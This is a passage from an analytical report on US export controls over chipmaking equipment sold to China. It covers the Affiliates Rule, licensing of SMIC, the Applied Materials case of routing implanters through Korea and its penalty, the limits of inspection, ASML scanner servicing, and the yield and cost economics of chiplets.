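The rule also shifted work from the agency to exporters. A seller could no longer rely on checking a customer's name against the government's screening list, because many restricted companies would not be on it. The seller had to find out who owned the customer, and BIS could penalise it even for an innocent mistake. If the seller could not establish how much of the customer a listed company owned, it had to resolve the doubt, apply for a licence or find an exception. A smaller stake or shared board members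 did not trigger the restriction, but the seller then had to investigate further.

The Affiliates Rule was in force for only six weeks before BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. The suspension was part of a trade deal that followed a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Busan, South Korea, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). BIS estimated that the suspension would reduce licence applications by 245 over the year. That figure covers every industry, so the number for chipmaking tools alone must be smaller, though a single application can cover many expensive machines.

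The restrictions were due to return automatically on 10 November 2026. Days before, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed them again, to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treated the extension as part of the truce between the two countries. China's commerce ministry also extended the suspension of its export restrictions on 16 American organisations by two months, as Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported. The future of the Affiliates Rule therefore depends at least partly on trade negotiations, regardless of how well it would stop evasion.

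In November 2025, while the rule was suspended, McGuire gave Congress examples of unlisted affiliates, including new SMIC fabs in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin. SMIC describes these as 28nm projects, but McGuire testified that evidence suggests they are working on more advanced processes. He also named Huawei-linked fabs, often across the street from listed ones. He said that ICRD, a listed chip research centre, had created a company called GTX to get around its restrictions. His testimony does not set out the evidence for each case. If he is right about the SMIC fabs, the end-user control already applies to any seller that knows about the more advanced work.

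Even if it were in force, the Affiliates Rule would close only part of this gap. It extends restrictions from a listed company to the companies it owns, but not to sister companies with an unlisted parent. Under this rule, listing Pengxinwei in 2022 would not have restricted SwaySure or Pengxinxu unless BIS had also listed their owner. The rule also would not affect subsidiaries of the DRAM maker CXMT, because CXMT is not on the Entity List.

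The House committee pointed out that companies can also cooperate without owning each other's shares. It wanted the restriction to cover any affiliate of a listed fab, even when the ownership stake is below 50%. BIS had asked for public comments on a lower threshold but chose 50% because exporters already apply that test under Treasury sanctions.

### Licences to supply SMIC

Some listed fabs receive American tools because BIS approves the sales. When it put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, it set a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm and below. It would judge all other applications case by case. The House committee obtained the results for two toolmakers, which it did not name:

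| Applications to supply SMIC or its affiliates | First toolmaker, January 2021 to December 2024 | Second toolmaker, January 2021 to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 110 | 39 |
| Denied | 22 | 5 |
| Returned without action | 32 | 13 |
| Still pending | 32 | 9 |
| Total | 196 | 66 |

BIS approved 56% of the first company's applications and 59% of the second's. Counting only applications that it approved or denied, the approval rates were 83% and 89%. These figures do not measure how much equipment SMIC received, because one application might cover a few spare parts and another tools for several fabs.

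These exports were lawful, and BIS was following its published policy. The committee thought the licences might have been for older-node equipment and were very unlikely to have covered tools specific to advanced nodes. But many tools that work at 28nm are also useful at 7nm, so a policy that denies only items "uniquely required" at 10nm and below can still let an advanced chipmaker get much of what it needs.

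Licence terms also vary within one corporate group. McGuire testified that several listed SMIC companies, including the one in Tianjin, had more permissive terms than their parent, as did XMC, a subsidiary of YMTC. By contrast, he described SMIC South, the site of China's largest 7nm line, as completely cut off from American technology. A fab with easier access could therefore pass tools or parts to one with stricter limits.

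### Foreign parts for Chinese toolmakers

A fab that cannot buy an American etching tool can buy a Chinese one, much of which may consist of foreign components. Toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from specialist suppliers, according to the House committee. Important ones include vacuum pumps, radio-frequency generators, gas-delivery units and the precision stages that move a wafer.

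The United States has put most Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List, so American suppliers need licences to sell to them. The allies have no similar restriction. McGuire testified that allied companies can sell components to China freely, except for those specially designed for tools under country-wide control. Japan and the United States are the two largest suppliers of components for chipmaking tools, and toolmakers often design their machines to accept competing suppliers' parts. A Chinese toolmaker that loses an American supplier may therefore be able to switch to a Japanese one without redesigning the whole machine.

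This trade is lawful and helps restricted fabs indirectly, because foreign suppliers sell to toolmakers that then sell to the fabs. Neither McGuire nor the committee put a value on it, so its importance is harder to judge than that of sales by ASML or Tokyo Electron. It probably matters most for the tools that Chinese companies already sell in volume, such as deposition and etching tools. It matters less for advanced scanners, because Chinese toolmakers still lack good enough optics.

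### How Applied Materials shipped implanters through Korea

Applied Materials had sold tools to SMIC since SMIC was founded in 2000. Between 2016 and 2020, SMIC bought 180 of its machines for about $1.4 billion, and most of them needed no licence. Applied Materials later shipped ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon, unlawfully. The shipments were unlawful because the customer was SMIC. Applied Materials could have sold the same machines, ordinary models in an older export class, 3B991, to many other Chinese fabs without a licence.

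BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) draws on the company's internal documents to describe the case. Applied Materials built the main modules of its implanters in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped them directly to customers. In spring 2020 its trade-compliance group began to discuss finishing some of them in South Korea, a plan the company called "dual-build". The group expected that the US government might soon restrict sales to SMIC and other customers as military end users.

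On 25 September 2020, BIS told Applied Materials by letter that it needed a licence to send certain equipment to SMIC. The company had made its last unlicensed direct shipment from Gloucester four days earlier. The day after the letter, a managing director at the subsidiary that made the implanters told staff that "we need to go into hyper drive on [South] Korea". In December, BIS added SMIC and several of its subsidiaries to the Entity List, which extended the licence requirement to everything subject to US export law.

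The new process worked as follows:

1. When SMIC placed an order, workers in Gloucester partly built the modules.
2. The company shipped these to its Korean subsidiary, along with almost all the other parts needed to finish them, including parts originally made outside the United States.
3. Workers in Korea completed the assembly and tested the modules. One type of module went into storage in Korea and left again unchanged.
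4. The Korean subsidiary sent the equipment to SMIC. An outer enclosure and a wafer-handling unit, both made in Asia, came separately from Singapore.

Applied Materials used this process only for SMIC. It continued to ship implanting equipment to every other customer from Gloucester.

Applied Materials was also applying for licences to ship directly, and was worried about how long they were taking. Losing SMIC's implanter orders would have cost it $112 million to $150 million in revenue a year, and BIS put the total cost of losing SMIC as a customer at more than $1 billion a year. In January 2021 a managing director at the company's implanter subsidiary warned that competitors were telling SMIC they could deliver immediately. SMIC was also pressing Applied Materials, saying that implanters were the bottleneck in expanding one of SMIC's Beijing companies.

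The first Korean shipment left in March 2021. By June 2022 Applied Materials had sent SMIC the equipment for 54 implanters, worth about $118.5 million. BIS also charged the company with two attempted shipments, in November 2020 and July 2022, each of equipment worth $3.9 million, for a total of 56 violations and about $126 million in goods. SMIC South was among the SMIC companies that received implanters, but the order does not identify the production lines that used them.

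### The company's legal argument

Applied Materials argued that the work in Korea made the implanters Korean. Under the customs-law concept of substantial transformation, a product can take the nationality of the country where it changes enough to become a different article. Applied's compliance group extended this idea to export controls, using a checklist that gave great weight to hours of labour in Korea. The company's computer system blocked shipments to SMIC, and staff overrode the block for equipment that passed the checklist.

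The argument would have had some merit if the implanters had been foreign-made. US export law usually doesn't apply to a foreign product if controlled American parts make up no more than 25% of its value and no foreign direct product rule applies. BIS had not yet written its December 2024 rules for chipmaking tools.

BIS rejected the first step of the argument because substantial transformation appears nowhere in the export regulations, which apply to American products wherever they are. Production for an SMIC order had begun in Massachusetts, and nearly all the parts had left from there solely to fill that order. Finishing and testing the equipment in another country did not make it a foreign product. The 25% test applies only to foreign products, so the company should not have applied it, and labour hours are irrelevant under either approach.

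This reasoning depends on production having started in the United States and on the Korean site having added little or nothing from other sources, so it does not bar all foreign assembly. A tool that Applied Materials designed and built in Korea, mainly from non-American parts, would have raised a different question in 2021. The foreign direct product rule for Footnote 5 companies, in force since December 2024, would probably cover such a tool too, because South Korea is not among the exempt countries.

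The order describes the company's position as a misunderstanding of the rules, but the law firm Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026) said BIS had cited "evidence of active evasion". Both descriptions can be partly true. The company set up the Korean process specifically to keep supplying a restricted customer, but it may also have believed that the process was legal. In the settlement, it admitted the conduct that BIS had alleged.

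### What the penalty deters

BIS (2026) announced the settlement on 12 February 2026. The $252.5 million penalty was the second-highest in the agency's history and twice the value of the goods, the maximum the law allows. Applied Materials must audit its China-related exports for 2026 and 2027. BIS imposed but suspended a three-year ban on the company's exports, which it can activate if the company fails to pay or complete the audits. The managers and compliance staff responsible no longer work at the company. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their investigations without action, according to Arnold & Porter.

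The penalty should discourage other American companies from copying the scheme, because it exceeds everything Applied Materials earned from the shipments and companies can no longer claim that the law was unclear. The possible export ban is a greater threat than the fine, since about 90% of the company's revenue came from abroad at the time.

The fine is small compared with the business that the company was trying to protect. It equals about 1% of Applied Materials' revenue in fiscal 2022. If the company made a 25% profit on the $1 billion or more that SMIC was worth to it each year, keeping SMIC as a customer for a single year would have covered the fine. A company also has to consider the chance that BIS will never find out. If it makes a 30% profit on each unlawful sale and risks a fine of twice the sale price, the expected fine exceeds the profit only when the company thinks the chance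 of detection is above 15%. That threshold is higher if the sale also protects later business.

The delay weakens the deterrent further. Nearly five years passed between the first shipment and the penalty, so SMIC could have been using the implanters for most of that time. The settlement does not require anyone to return them, and it costs SMIC nothing. A restricted chipmaker still has reason to press a supplier to ship quickly, because the supplier alone bears the legal risk.

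A penalty under US law also doesn't affect the lawful routes. After February 2026, a Japanese company could still sell a listed fab any tool that Japanese rules and the remaining US rules allowed, and an American company could still supply many unlisted affiliates. Strict enforcement may even send more orders to Tokyo Electron. Applied Materials worried in 2021 about losing SMIC to foreign competitors.

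## Can the use of a tool be checked or limited after delivery?

Governments and toolmakers can often check where a large chipmaking tool is, but they cannot easily check which chips it makes. The owner can switch a scanner from 28nm to 7nm work without moving it, and holds most of the evidence of the change. Suppliers have more influence over a machine's condition, because a scanner needs regular maintenance, spare parts and software. ASML still maintains scanners in China, including at fabs that American companies have stopped supporting entirely.

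### How a seller judges a fab

US law requires a seller to get a licence if it knows that a Chinese fab makes advanced-node chips, but does not require it to prove that the fab makes only 28nm chips. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability, and a seller cannot escape the rule by deliberately avoiding the facts. A careful company therefore asks the customer for a written statement of how it will use the tool, then compares the statement with the fab's public plans, ownership and equipment orders.

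A fab's equipment order can reveal that it plans to make 7nm chips, because 7nm production needs more deposition, etching and measuring tools per scanner than 28nm production does. But no single seller sees the whole order. ASML knows about the scanners and Lam Research knows about its own etching tools, but both may be unaware of what the fab has bought from a Chinese toolmaker. A fab can also make 28nm chips for a year, as it promised, and then change its plans.

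Engineers who install and maintain the tools learn more than sales staff do, because they work inside the fab and see how it runs them. They come closest to being permanent inspectors, but their employer loses business if they find a reason to stop selling.

### What an inspection can establish

BIS can ask to see American goods before it grants a licence or after delivery, and it posts export control officers at US embassies and consulates to do this. Under a 2004 understanding between the US and China, China's Ministry of Commerce arranges officers' visits to Chinese fabs and its officials go along, so the fabs have advance notice.

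Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes exports to it harder. After another 60 days, BIS can start moving the company to the Entity List. China's commerce ministry became more cooperative after the policy took effect, and in December 2022 BIS took about two dozen Chinese organisations off the Unverified List after completing checks.

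This pressure can get an officer into the fab to match a tool's serial number to a shipping record. Finding out which node the fab runs is much harder. The best evidence would be its masks, its process records or a wafer cut open and examined under an electron microscope, and chipmakers guard all of these closely, even from friendly visitors. An officer who found the tool in the right place would have no reason to object, even if the fab was using it to make 7nm wafers.

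Laboratories such as TechInsights can identify a 7nm chip once it is on sale. This identification is good evidence that SMIC makes 7nm chips, but it does not show which SMIC building made a particular chip.

BIS also has little legal basis for inspecting the most important machines. A scanner that ASML ships from the Netherlands under a Dutch licence is usually outside US export law, so the Dutch government would have to arrange its own access.

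### The agency's capacity

In 2024 BIS had about a dozen export control officers worldwide, and only one or two of them covered mainland China. They were responsible for every kind of controlled product, not just chipmaking tools. Staff in Washington can read the 306 advance notices a year that BIS expected under its exception for listed mature-node fabs, but very few people can visit the fabs.

Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* reported growing objections from both parties to proposed cuts to the agency's budget. The House Select Committee on the CCP wanted more money for enforcement and analysis, newer computer systems, easier hiring, and a programme to reward people who report violations. McGuire testified that both the Biden and Trump administrations had asked for more resources for BIS. He thought it needed better technical staff and wider access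 to classified systems.

BIS has so few inspectors that it depends on companies to check their own customers, but it has been giving those companies less help. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, wrote that the Commerce Department emphasises enforcement and engages less with industry. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* found that penalties were rising while government training and outreach had slowed. Large penalties encourage companies to look closely at their customers but don't provide access to the customers' process records.

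McGuire prefers a country-wide control, which relies less on checking. It leaves fewer opportunities for diversion because no Chinese fab can receive the tool and pass it on. The American Enterprise Institute report similarly argues for controlling scanners by measurable properties, such as overlay and lens aperture, so that officials would not have to prove what a buyer intended. Both proposals would also stop sales to fabs that really make 28nm chips.

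### Documented and suspected diversion

A tool's use can change in two ways after delivery. The owner can keep it where it is and make different chips, or send it to another fab, and only the second leaves an empty space on the factory floor.

The Applied Materials case is well documented, but it involved an American company supplying a restricted customer from abroad, not one Chinese fab passing a tool to another. Public claims about diversion inside China have much weaker support.

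McGuire made the most specific claims in his testimony about SMIC's unlisted 28nm projects: Jingcheng in Beijing, Lingang in Shanghai and Xiqing in Tianjin. He believed all three were working at nodes well below 28nm and saw a significant risk that SMIC's unlisted companies would divert tools to its restricted ones. His government work on these controls gives his view some weight, but he did not publish the evidence.

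*US raises alarm over possible EUV machine in China* (Chen, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Trump administration had confronted ASML with concerns that one of its most advanced machines might have reached China. Moving a complete EUV scanner secretly would be difficult, since McGuire says one takes three Boeing 747s to ship, but parts would be much easier to move.

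| Claim | Public basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials supplied SMIC through South Korea without licences | The company admitted the conduct in a settlement | Documented unlawful export |
| SMIC sites described as 28nm are working on more advanced processes | McGuire's testimony | Alleged, without published evidence |
| Hua Hong's affiliate Huali is developing 7nm chips | Press reports, McGuire's testimony and US letters to toolmakers | Strong enough for the US government to act on |
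| An EUV scanner reached China | Unnamed sources | Suspected |

Some published examples do not support the claim that imported tools are diverted after delivery. According to the American Enterprise Institute report, SMIC has been testing a scanner designed for 28nm and now uses it for 7nm. This appears to be the Chinese-made prototype from Yuliangsheng. If so, it shows that a 28nm scanner can do finer work, but not that an imported machine was diverted.

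### Upgrades to older scanners

In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese fabs were improving older ASML immersion scanners without ASML's help. According to *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* in Tom's Hardware, SMIC and other state-backed chipmakers had been doing this for about a year. They obtained better wafer stages, optical parts, sensors and control systems through secondary markets, including some from machines dismantled outside China. Independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, installed and calibrated the parts.

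The upgrades improve how steadily the scanner holds the wafer and how accurately it aligns each pattern with the one before, which can raise the yield at 7nm. They do not change the wavelength or the lens's numerical aperture, so the smallest features the scanner can print in a single exposure stay the same size.

The NXT:1980i's specified overlay of 1.6nm applies when the wafer returns to the same stage of the same machine. WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) gives 2.5nm if the second exposure is on a different machine. On a 20nm line, that raises the error from 8% to 12.5%. A fab can get the better figure by keeping each wafer on one scanner, but wafers then have to wait for that scanner even when another is free.

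The scanner causes only part of the final error. The wafer also bends as films build up on it, and the measuring tools are imperfect. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

total error = √(scanner² + other²)

If the other sources of error contribute 2nm, a scanner with 1.6nm of error brings the total to about 2.6nm. Upgrading the scanner to 1.2nm lowers the total only to about 2.3nm. The 2nm figure is an assumption, but any fab will get diminishing returns from better stages and sensors unless it also improves its deposition and measurement.

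Tom's Hardware wrote that ASML may provide basic maintenance but not upgrades that improve performance beyond narrow thresholds. The BIS rule of December 2024 also limited software that could help fabs reconfigure scanners for multi-patterning, according to the American Enterprise Institute report. These rules restrain ASML and companies that need licences, but they have less effect on used parts from dismantled machines, especially since an inspector may struggle to tell a like-for-like replacement from an upgrade.

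The upgrades also weaken the 1.50nm overlay threshold for US country-wide controls. An owner who improves an NXT:1980i's overlay by just 0.1nm has a scanner that would have needed a licence under US rules for export to any Chinese buyer.

### How many ASML machines are in China?

Published counts range from about 350 to about 1,400 because they cover different machines and different dates.

The lower figure, 343, is for immersion scanners. WinFuture attributes it to the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, which estimated how many ASML had delivered since 2012. Huxiu's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026) divides them into 270 NXT:1980i machines, 28 newer ones, and about 45 that are NXT:1970i or earlier. The two accounts give different model names for six of the newer machines, which does not affect the total. Both caution that no outsider knows how many of the scanners still run, so 343 is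 the number imported rather than the number working.

The higher figure comes from ASML's head of China, Shen Bo, who told TMTPost (2023) that the company would have installed nearly 1,400 lithography and metrology machines in the country by the end of 2023. The total includes dry scanners and metrology machines, which measure patterns but do not print them, and it goes back to ASML's first delivery to China in 1988. Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025 (Updated)* reported ASML as saying that most of the DUV machines it supplies to Chinese customers are for "mature and mid-critical" nodes. Liang and Hsiao, in *Approximately 1,400 ASML equipment installed in China*, likewise expected most of the machines to have limited use for advanced chips.

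The dates explain more of the gap than is apparent at first. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 NXT:1980i scanners in 2024 and 89 in 2025. Subtracting those 179 leaves at most 164 immersion scanners at the end of 2023, when Shen gave his figure, so they made up no more than about 12% of the 1,400. ASML has also shipped many dry scanners to China since then, so the current total of its machines there would be higher than 1,400.

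More than half of the immersion scanners, 179 of 343, are therefore less than three years old. ASML's accounts are not detailed enough to confirm the yearly estimates, though the 2024 figure matches the 90 machines implied by the House committee's data. Newer machines should be easier to keep running without the manufacturer's help, at least for the first few years.

### What keeps a scanner running

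Parts of a scanner's laser wear out with use. Dirt and heat affect the optics, and the stages and sensors slowly drift out of adjustment. The scanner can still print wafers after a small drift, but more of the chips will fail.

Chinese fabs can do some routine maintenance themselves, but Huxiu wrote that they depend heavily on ASML to calibrate the main modules, find complicated faults and repair or replace major parts. They also need software updates when they change a process. ASML's subsidiary Cymer, in California, makes many of the light sources, which gives the United States some influence over the Dutch company's machines. The Japanese company Gigaphoton makes competing light sources.

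At its DUV training centre in Shanghai, ASML also teaches its customers' engineers, alongside its own, to troubleshoot and maintain its machines. A fab that lost ASML's support would therefore start with trained engineers but lack new parts and ASML's internal knowledge.

### American, Dutch and Japanese rules on servicing

In addition to tool sales, US rules restrict support for advanced-node fabs. McGuire testified that American companies stopped all on-site and remote maintenance at those fabs. He said that US allies largely do not restrict servicing, and that their companies keep staff at advanced Chinese fabs, including SMIC's and Huawei's.

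| Supplier | At a fab that makes advanced-node chips | At an unlisted 28nm fab |
|---|---|---|
| American toolmaker | Licence needed; companies have stopped support | Generally allowed for tools outside the country-wide list |
| ASML | Basic maintenance continues, with limits on upgrades and American parts | Maintenance continues |
| Japanese toolmaker | Largely unrestricted | Largely unrestricted |

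Peter Wennink, ASML's former chief executive, said that the company could service most tools in China but not with spare parts from the United States, according to Tom's Hardware. ASML can use a suitable part from elsewhere if it has one. If it doesn't, the fab may have to wait for a part or find one on the secondary market.

McGuire would extend the American restriction to foreign companies through General Prohibition 10, an existing rule that bars people from servicing or using an item they know was exported unlawfully. He suggested that BIS should presume that every Chinese fab with a Footnote 5 listing has probably acquired tools unlawfully or makes chips unlawfully. Because the evidence of diversion is weak, BIS would be stopping work on each fab's machines based on a suspicion about the whole group. CNAS calls the legal basis clear, but the Dutch government would almost certainly contest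 it. The Dutch already oppose a US bill that would ban such servicing across China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) and Huxiu.

### Would the scanners wear out without ASML?

CNAS argues that only ASML can provide the specialised maintenance the scanners need, and that cutting China off would "significantly degrade" China's immersion fleet within a year. CNAS writes that a machine might last 30 years with regular servicing. McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its DUV scanners running at all without ASML.

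The short timetable depends largely on a claim that each machine needs servicing by ASML about every six months. CNAS attributes this claim to one semiconductor manufacturing expert, and the American Enterprise Institute report gives the same interval. Neither provides data on how quickly scanners lose accuracy after a missed visit, so the interval doesn't establish how long they would remain usable without service.

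ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argues that new technicians would soon take over the repairs, and that China would keep the skills even if the policy later changed, according to Huxiu. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports a similar warning from ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, about China developing competing technology. Both men have an obvious interest in the question, because servicing and upgrades brought ASML €3.3 billion worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, more than a quarter of its revenue.

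The reported upgrades support Fouquet on one point, because if independent engineers can replace and calibrate a wafer stage, ASML is not the only organisation that can do difficult work on its scanners. But the reports do not show that those engineers could support hundreds of machines for years, or make new lenses and lasers when used ones run out.

How long spare machines would help depends on what breaks. Suppose 30% of the 343 scanners, or about 103, each lose one major module in a year, and no new parts are available. If the failures are random, engineers can dismantle some of the broken machines to repair the rest. If each dismantled scanner supplies enough modules to repair four others, they lose only about 21 machines, and the working fleet falls by 6% instead of 30%. But if the same part has worn out in every broken machine, dismantling them provides no replacements, and all 103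 are lost. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the most effective restriction would target parts that wear out on every scanner and that Chinese suppliers cannot make.

China also has far more scanners than its AI chips require. Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies, according to the American Enterprise Institute report. If a wafer yields 20 working dies and needs 50 immersion exposures, the target requires 80,000 wafers and 4 million exposures. A good scanner that makes 100,000 exposures a month would make 1.2 million a year, so three or four scanners could meet the target. More would be needed if machines are often idle or yields are worse, and SMIC also needs scanners for its phone chips. Even so, losing half of its scanners might not reduce China's output of AI chips if SMIC can give those chips priority.

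If a servicing ban put some scanners out of action, SMIC could reserve its best remaining ones for 7nm work, but without proper calibration they would all lose accuracy over time. An extra error of 3nm is 15% of the width of a 20nm line but less than 7% of a 45nm line, so yields would suffer at 7nm well before they did at 28nm. A scanner that was no longer accurate enough for 7nm could still do mature-node work for years. A servicing ban is therefore a plausible way to limit advanced chips but a poor way to stop growth at 28nm.

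In *Lithography War* (2026), @lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in lithography, objects to a ban for a different reason. If ASML had to leave, the engineer argues, the Chinese toolmaker Aishengna could service some 350 scanners, take them apart and learn from the data they generate. Those data would reveal how ASML improves its machines, which would help China build the scanners it cannot buy. The engineer thinks losing this knowledge to China would matter far more than the chips the scanners make today, which will become obsolete.

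This concern is serious, but the extra loss may be smaller than it sounds. Chinese companies already own the scanners and, if the Financial Times is right, have already replaced some of their main parts. The engineer says even the fabs cannot see the most valuable data, so Aishengna would first have to get past whatever protects it. Building copies would also require optics that Chinese suppliers still cannot match. ASML's departure could still help Aishengna over several years, because it would remove a contractual restraint and create a large market for Aishengna's service staff.

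CNAS, by contrast, expects China's shortage of experienced lithography engineers to slow its development of new scanners, because engineers who are repairing old ASML scanners are unavailable to develop Chinese ones. That is probably true in the first year or two of a ban. Later, the repair work would train more engineers, which makes Fouquet's prediction more convincing.

### Fabs that have already lost American servicing

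The most useful case is SMIC South, which makes 7nm chips without American support. McGuire testified that it still receives tools and maintenance from allied countries, and that this support has helped the most advanced Chinese fabs keep operating, expand and improve their yields. SMIC introduced its N+3 process in late 2025, three years after American companies had to stop supporting its advanced production.

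American toolmakers also withdrew staff from the flash-memory maker YMTC in October 2022. Making flash memory depends especially on deep etching and deposition, in which American companies are strong, but YMTC continued production. An advanced fab can therefore keep running for several years without American engineers.

Some American tools may be easier for China to maintain than a scanner. SemiWiki's *China's hoard of chip-making tools* quoted a speaker who said that China's copies of an American etching tool had improved so much between 2010 and 2023 that the spare parts were interchangeable. If so, a Chinese toolmaker can supply the imported machine with parts it already makes. No Chinese company yet makes enough immersion scanners, or good enough ones, to do the same for ASML's.

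These cases do not test what would happen if ASML left too. SMIC South lost one group of suppliers but kept ASML, which maintains its most difficult machines. Its survival counts against the idea that any loss of servicing quickly closes a fab. It is much weaker evidence about CNAS's prediction for scanners, because no large Chinese fab has yet had to run them for years without ASML.

### Location tracking and remote disabling

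The House committee recommended that toolmakers build location tracking into equipment they are still allowed to sell to China, notify BIS of exports and sell only to the final user. Tracking would help most with medium-sized tools such as deposition and etching chambers, which a company can move between fabs more easily than a scanner. Selling directly to the user would remove some of the middlemen who can obscure where a tool ends up.

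A tracker would not detect a change of use inside one building. If McGuire is right about SMIC's three sites, the tools there could be where SMIC promised to put them. Spare parts are also too small and numerous to track individually. An owner could block or remove a tracker, though the loss of signal would show the seller which machine to ask about.

The Chinese government would probably object to such devices. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed location checks for AI chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoor" risks in a chip it sold there. A fab has even more reason than a data centre to keep out a foreign company's transmitter.

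Remote disabling would be a stronger measure, because it could stop a machine whatever the owner was making. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its EUV scanners in Taiwan if China invaded, but that does not mean it could do the same to older DUV scanners in China. A fab that expected a shutdown order could disconnect its machines from outside networks. Someone would also have to establish that the fab had broken the rules before sending the order. Customers in other countries might worry about buying a scanner that a foreign government could switch off.

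ASML would find it hard to add either feature to the scanners already in China without the owners' consent. The best opportunity is during servicing, when the owner needs something from the company. ASML could supply some parts or software only after a location check, or after reviewing records of how many exposures each wafer receives. A 28nm wafer needs far fewer repeated exposures than a 7nm one, so these records could reveal a change of use that an ordinary inspection would miss, provided the fab could not alter the records. A complete servicing ban would remove this opportunity and keep out the engineers who now see inside the fab.

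The Centre for Technology & Statecraft's proposal would preserve some of that access. According to WinFuture, the proposal would stop all new sales of immersion scanners to China but restrict maintenance and spare parts only for machines in advanced fabs. ASML could continue to visit 28nm fabs. The American Enterprise Institute prefers to base the restriction on the machine's capability, so that no one has to decide which fabs are advanced. That would be easier to enforce, but it would cover most of the immersion scanners in China, including those that have never made anything newer than 28nm.

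## How do chiplets put older-node silicon into AI systems?

Chiplets let a designer move circuits that gain little from a newer process off the compute die and onto cheaper silicon. The interposer and the power chips are the parts of an AI system that usually come from fabs at 28nm or above, while separate input/output dies have mostly come from newer processes. Chiplets also let a fab make several small compute dies instead of one large one. This probably matters more to Huawei, because it raises the number of working processors SMIC can get from each 7nm wafer.

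### Why some circuits stay on older nodes

Arithmetic circuits shrink with almost every node because their transistors only have to switch on and off, so they can be tiny. Circuits that connect the chip to the rest of the system shrink much less. An output driver has to push a signal through the package and along a circuit board, often at a voltage that would damage the smallest transistors. It also feeds a metal contact that is tens of micrometres wide at any node.

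Analogue circuits often depend on pairs of transistors that behave alike. Random differences between two transistors are roughly inversely proportional to the square root of their area, so cutting the area to a quarter doubles the mismatch. Power circuits need wide transistors and thick wires to carry large currents, even on a finer process.

Suppose a 100mm² die is 70% arithmetic circuits and 30% input/output and analogue circuits. Moving it to a newer node halves the area of the arithmetic but doesn't shrink the rest, so the die still takes up 65mm². If older silicon costs 1 unit per square millimetre and newer silicon costs 2, the whole die costs 100 units on the older node and 130 on the newer one. A designer who moves only the arithmetic pays 70 units for it and 30 for an older-node die with the other circuits, or 100 in total. Splitting the die is therefore cheaper than moving all of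 it if joining the two dies costs less than 30 units.

In *Chiplet Actuary*, Feng and Ma (2022) modelled a similar choice for a family of processors that share a central die. Making the central die at 14nm instead of 7nm cut total costs by more than 10%, and by almost half for a product that contained only that die. Their model leaves out performance and power, so it suits circuits that don't benefit from a newer node and is of little use for arithmetic circuits.

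### The parts that older fabs can supply

| Part | Typical process | Usually 28nm or older? |
|---|---|---|
| Input/output die | 14nm in AMD's 2019 server processor, 6nm in its 2022 successor | No, though slower connections can use 28nm |
| Silicon interposer or bridge | 65nm or 55nm | Yes |
| Base die under HBM | Memory makers' own older processes up to HBM3E; 12nm or newer in some HBM4 | Increasingly no |
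| Power chips | 180nm to 55nm | Yes |

An interposer is mostly wiring and often has no transistors at all. Its finest wires typically repeat about every 800nm, ten times the finest pitch an immersion scanner can print in one exposure. Size is a harder problem than wire pitch, because a scanner exposes at most about 858mm² at a time and an interposer for several large dies and their memory is bigger than that. The fab therefore has to stitch neighbouring exposures together. A bridge avoids stitching because it is a small piece of silicon that sits under the edges of two neighbouring dies and carries only the wires between them.

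The base die is the lowest layer of an HBM stack and passes data between the memory dies above it and the processor. For years, memory makers built it on older processes. For HBM4, which reached volume production in 2026, SK Hynix switched to a 12nm TSMC process and Samsung to its own 4nm process. A Chinese company making an earlier generation of HBM could still use a base die made on an older process.

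Power chips convert a server's supply voltage to the level the processor needs, often below one volt. An accelerator that uses 700 watts at 0.8 volts draws 875 amps, so it needs many of these chips. Most sit on the circuit board around the package, so each AI server adds to demand for mature-node wafers even if its accelerator does not use chiplets.

### How smaller dies raise yield

The case for dividing the compute die itself rests on defects. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the random-defect formula, yield = e^(−A × D), gives:

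- 800mm² die: e^(−8 × 0.2) = e^(−1.6), or about 20%
- 200mm² die: e^(−2 × 0.2) = e^(−0.4), or about 67%

Splitting an 800mm² die into four 200mm² dies reduces waste because manufacturers can test the small dies before assembly, so one defect wastes 200mm² of silicon instead of 800mm². Engineers call dies that pass these tests "known good dies". Splitting the die doesn't reduce the number of defects in the silicon, so without testing, the chance that four small dies picked at random all work is 0.67⁴, or 20%, the same as for the large die.

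Links between the dies reduce the gain. Feng and Ma assume that these links occupy 10% of the area, a figure based on AMD's server processors. If each die grows from 200mm² to 220mm², fewer fit on a wafer and their yield falls to 64%. Assembly lowers the output further, because four dies have to bond to an interposer and the interposer to the package below it. The table shows the number of working processors from silicon equal in area to 100 of the large dies, ignoring waste at the wafer's edge.

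| Design | Working processors |
|---|---|
| One 800mm² die | 20 |
| Four 200mm² dies, with no losses from links or assembly | 67 |
| Four 220mm² dies, including links | 59 |
| The same, with each of five bonding steps 99% successful | 56 |
| The same, with each step 95% successful | 45 |

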